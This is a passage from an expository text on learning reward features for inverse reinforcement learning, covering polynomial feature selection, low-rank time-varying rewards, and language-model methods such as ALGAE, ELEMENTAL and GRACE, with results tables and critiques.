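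Baimukashev and colleagues give a statistical reason for using the state variables and their products as candidate features. Maximum entropy learning adjusts the weights until the learner's average feature values match the expert's. Matching the averages of the variables matches the mean state. Matching the averages of their products as well matches the variances and covariances, because the covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

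An expert might keep a cart near the centre of a track, while a poor controller sends it equally far to the left and right. The average position is the same, but the average squared position is much larger for the poor controller. Quadratic features can still miss differences in the shape of the distribution. A cart that spends half its time at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and variance as one whose positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

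The next step selects a few candidates, without any planning:

1. Estimate how common each state is by placing a small bell curve on every recorded state and averaging them.
2. Multiply these densities along each demonstration and take the logarithm of the result.
3. Score each candidate by how well its total along a demonstration predicts that logarithm. The score is an F-statistic, which is large when a straight line fits well.
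4. Keep the candidates with the highest scores, and learn their weights with maximum entropy learning.

The third step relies on the maximum entropy model, in which a path's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant. But multiplying the densities treats the states as independent. A state can also be common because the dynamics lead there, whether or not the expert prefers it. For example, a pendulum that starts at the bottom has to pass through low positions on its way up.

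Scoring candidates separately can also discard a feature that is needed alongside another. Suppose the log-probability falls with the squared distance of brightness from 0.5, and the demonstrations lie symmetrically on either side. Brightness then has no linear relationship with the log-probability and scores zero, while its square scores above zero. If the algorithm keeps only the square, the reward can rise or fall with brightness but cannot peak at 0.5.

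Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm (Acrobot) above a certain height. The experts were policies trained on the true reward. They supplied 200 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 100 for the third. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, and higher is better.

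| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random candidates | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected candidates | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark policy trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

The quadratic terms made a large difference on all three tasks. Selection clearly raised the score only on CartPole, where using all 14 candidates gave about a quarter of the reward that the selected features did. On the other two tasks, the selected features brought the learner's states, but not its score, closer to the expert's. Baimukashev and colleagues consider the method's results satisfactory on all three, though its Acrobot policy took nearly twice as many steps as the benchmark. The hand-picked features used for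 comparison failed on two tasks, even though the researchers had refined them by trial and error.

The state variables and the polynomial's degree determine the candidate features, so the designer does not have to list them. The designer still has to choose good variables. For example, the pendulum task describes the angle by its sine and cosine, and the cosine already gives the height of the pendulum's tip. The designer also decides how many candidates to keep.

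### The fewest features that explain a changing reward

We can also look for the smallest set of features that would explain the behaviour, instead of generating a large pool. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for rewards that change over time, where the features stay fixed but their weights change. For example, an agent might explore, look for water when it becomes thirsty, and then go home.

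Write the reward of every state-action pair at time t as a column, and put the columns side by side:

R = [ r₀ r₁ … r_T₋₁ ].

If every column of R is a weighted sum of the same K features, the rank of R (its number of linearly independent columns) is at most K. Any matrix of rank K can also be built from K features. Suppose the rewards for being at home and at the water are (2, 0), then (1, 1), then (0, 2). The third column is twice the second minus the first, so the rank is 2. If the columns were (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), the single feature (1, 2) would be enough, with weights 1, 2 and 3.

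As in GenPQR, the expert's policy determines the reward except for an arbitrary number for each state, which here can also differ between time steps. Choosing these numbers to give R the lowest possible rank is hard to do directly, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise R's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, and minimising the sum tends to make many of them exactly zero, much as RCAL's penalty on absolute values does for rewards. The new problem is convex, so a solver can find its global minimum, though the resulting matrix may not have the lowest possible rank.

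Counting features this way is uninformative when the reward never changes, because all the columns are identical, the rank is 1, and the single "feature" is the entire reward.

In the test, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps, and the reward weights on a home cell and a water cell drifted over time. The method recovered both features more cleanly than an earlier approach for changing rewards, but the earlier approach received far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many. The features are not unique, since "home plus water" and "home minus water" would explain the rewards equally well. Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before plotting them, but a designer could not do this without knowing the true features.

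They also tested transfer to a grid with barriers and to one with "sticky" cells that are hard to leave. The scores are log-likelihoods of paths drawn from the best policy under the true reward, so higher is better.

| Policy | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best under the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| From the fewest-features reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| From the earlier changing-reward method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
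| From a fixed maximum entropy reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Original policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The new reward closed 94 per cent of the gap between the unchanged policy and the best one on the first grid, and 73 per cent on the second. For this test, however, the researchers supplied the expert's exact policy. When they estimate the policy from demonstrations, they allow for an error in each action's log-probability that depends on how often the expert visited the state. Their formula gives an allowance, after 1,000 visits and at 95 per cent confidence, of 0.27 for an action taken 20 per cent of the time and about 6 for one taken 5 per cent of the time.

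A companion method in the same paper looks for the fewest changes in the reward over time. In a test problem, it found all five changes from 8 million trajectories, but only about one from 200,000. Neither method needs a designer to list features, but both need known dynamics and a very accurate estimate of the policy at every time step, which can require a lot of data.

### Asking a language model what is missing

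The features so far come from formulas, which have no information about what cups or laptops are. In Masked IRL, Hwang and colleagues used a language model to select relevant numbers from an existing list. Other researchers use language models to write new features.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a loop much like MMPBoost's, with a language model in place of the weak learner. The method, ALGAE, learns weights for the current features and finds the best path under them. It then prompts the language model with that path and the demonstration to name the one feature that best explains the difference, and to write code that computes it.

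In one test, a simulated robot arm carried a coffee cup and had to keep it away from a laptop. When the goal moved, ALGAE's reward led to paths that scored 0.90 on a scale where the best path scores 1. A reward learned directly from the 97 state measurements scored 0.40, and one that the language model wrote without the demonstration scored 0.63. In the task of keeping away from a person, ALGAE's reward did no better than the one written without a demonstration (0.66 versus 0.67).

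The prompt made these features fairly easy to guess. It described a fragile cup at risk of slipping, and the only objects it listed besides the table were a person and a laptop. ALGAE also stopped adding features when its path matched the demonstration on the true features, which would be unknown in practice. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the method works only when the language model's prior matches the user's preferences.

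*ELEMENTAL* (Chen and Gombolay, 2024) gives a vision-language model pictures of a demonstration, a task description, and the simulator's code for the state. The model writes several features at once, and maximum entropy learning sets their weights. The model then receives the feature totals of the demonstration and of the learned behaviour, and revises the features. Without this revision, the score for turning an object in a robot hand fell from 22.97 to 0.02.

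Comparing feature totals can fail to reveal a missing feature. The careful driver and the one who speeds only past police have the same totals for "fast" and "police", so the comparison would not show that "fast and police" is missing. ALGAE avoids this problem because its language model receives the whole paths.

The simulated tasks were public before the language model's training ended, so the model might have memorized their rewards. Chen and Gombolay therefore changed one task so that a four-legged robot had to run backwards instead of forwards. ELEMENTAL scored 9.30 on the changed task, compared with 5.62 for Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward without demonstrations. Each score is the best of three runs. The results support learning the weights from demonstrations, but the model could still have memorized useful features.

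### GRACE: testing and revising reward code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the entire reward as a Python program, then improves the program with an evolutionary search.

1. The language model reads states from expert demonstrations and writes an initial set of reward programs.
2. The algorithm scores each program by how well it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to negative ones, such as states from random behaviour.
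3. It picks programs to revise, favouring those with high scores. For each, the language model receives the code, some states that the program handled badly and the rewards it gave them.
4. The algorithm pools the old and revised programs, keeps the best, and returns to step 3.
5. Optionally, it trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's states to the negative examples.

The score is

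f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states,

where D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a|s)) and π(a|s) is the learner's probability of the action taken. If that probability is always 0.5, a program that gives 2 to expert states and −2 to negative ones scores −0.30. A program that gives zero to everything scores −1.50. The algorithm picks programs in proportion to exp(f), so it is 3.3 times as likely to revise the first.

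One published example comes from BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with instructions such as "go to the red ball". An early program counted the task as complete when the agent was within one cell of the target, or when the target had disappeared from view. A later version required the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent. It used the agent's direction to find that cell, then compared the cell's contents with the instruction. FIRL could have used this condition only if the designer had supplied it.

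GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task, while the comparison method, GAIL, used 2,000. GAIL trains a neural network to distinguish the expert from the learner. The table gives success rates for agents trained on each reward.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open a door identified by location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
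| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE can outperform the true reward because its programs often give partial credit for progress toward the goal, while the true reward comes only at the end. The last three tasks are the best test of how much the results depend on the language model's prior knowledge, because Sapora and colleagues invented them to avoid puzzles the model might have seen. Two were too hard even with the true reward, so they provide little evidence. On the third, GRACE did much worse than the true reward, although its programs had perfectly separated expert from negative states on held-out data.

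The search rejects a wrong program only if some recorded state exposes the mistake. When the task was to open two doors in order, GRACE often proposed rewards that ignored the order. For the sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. A negative example that shows the mistake fixes such errors, but someone has to provide it or a trained agent has to produce it by chance. When the task was to set a timer on a phone, the negative examples came from other apps, so a program that only recognised the Clock app could have separated many of them from the positive examples. The published program goes further and compares the digits on the screen with the requested time. That check probably comes more from the language model's prior knowledge than from the negative examples.

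Prior knowledge is less useful when the state is an unlabelled list of numbers. For simulated walking robots, the language model wrote code to compare the statistics of expert and negative states, then built rewards from the differences. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, this gave an average return of 2,143, close to the 2,212 obtained with the true reward. On Humanoid, which has many more state variables, GRACE reached 5,809, compared with 6,455 for the true reward and 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

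A person can read these programs, but their comments are not always accurate. In the published Hopper reward, a comment describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first state variable, but the line below it adds twice the smaller of zero and that variable, which lowers the reward whenever the variable is negative.
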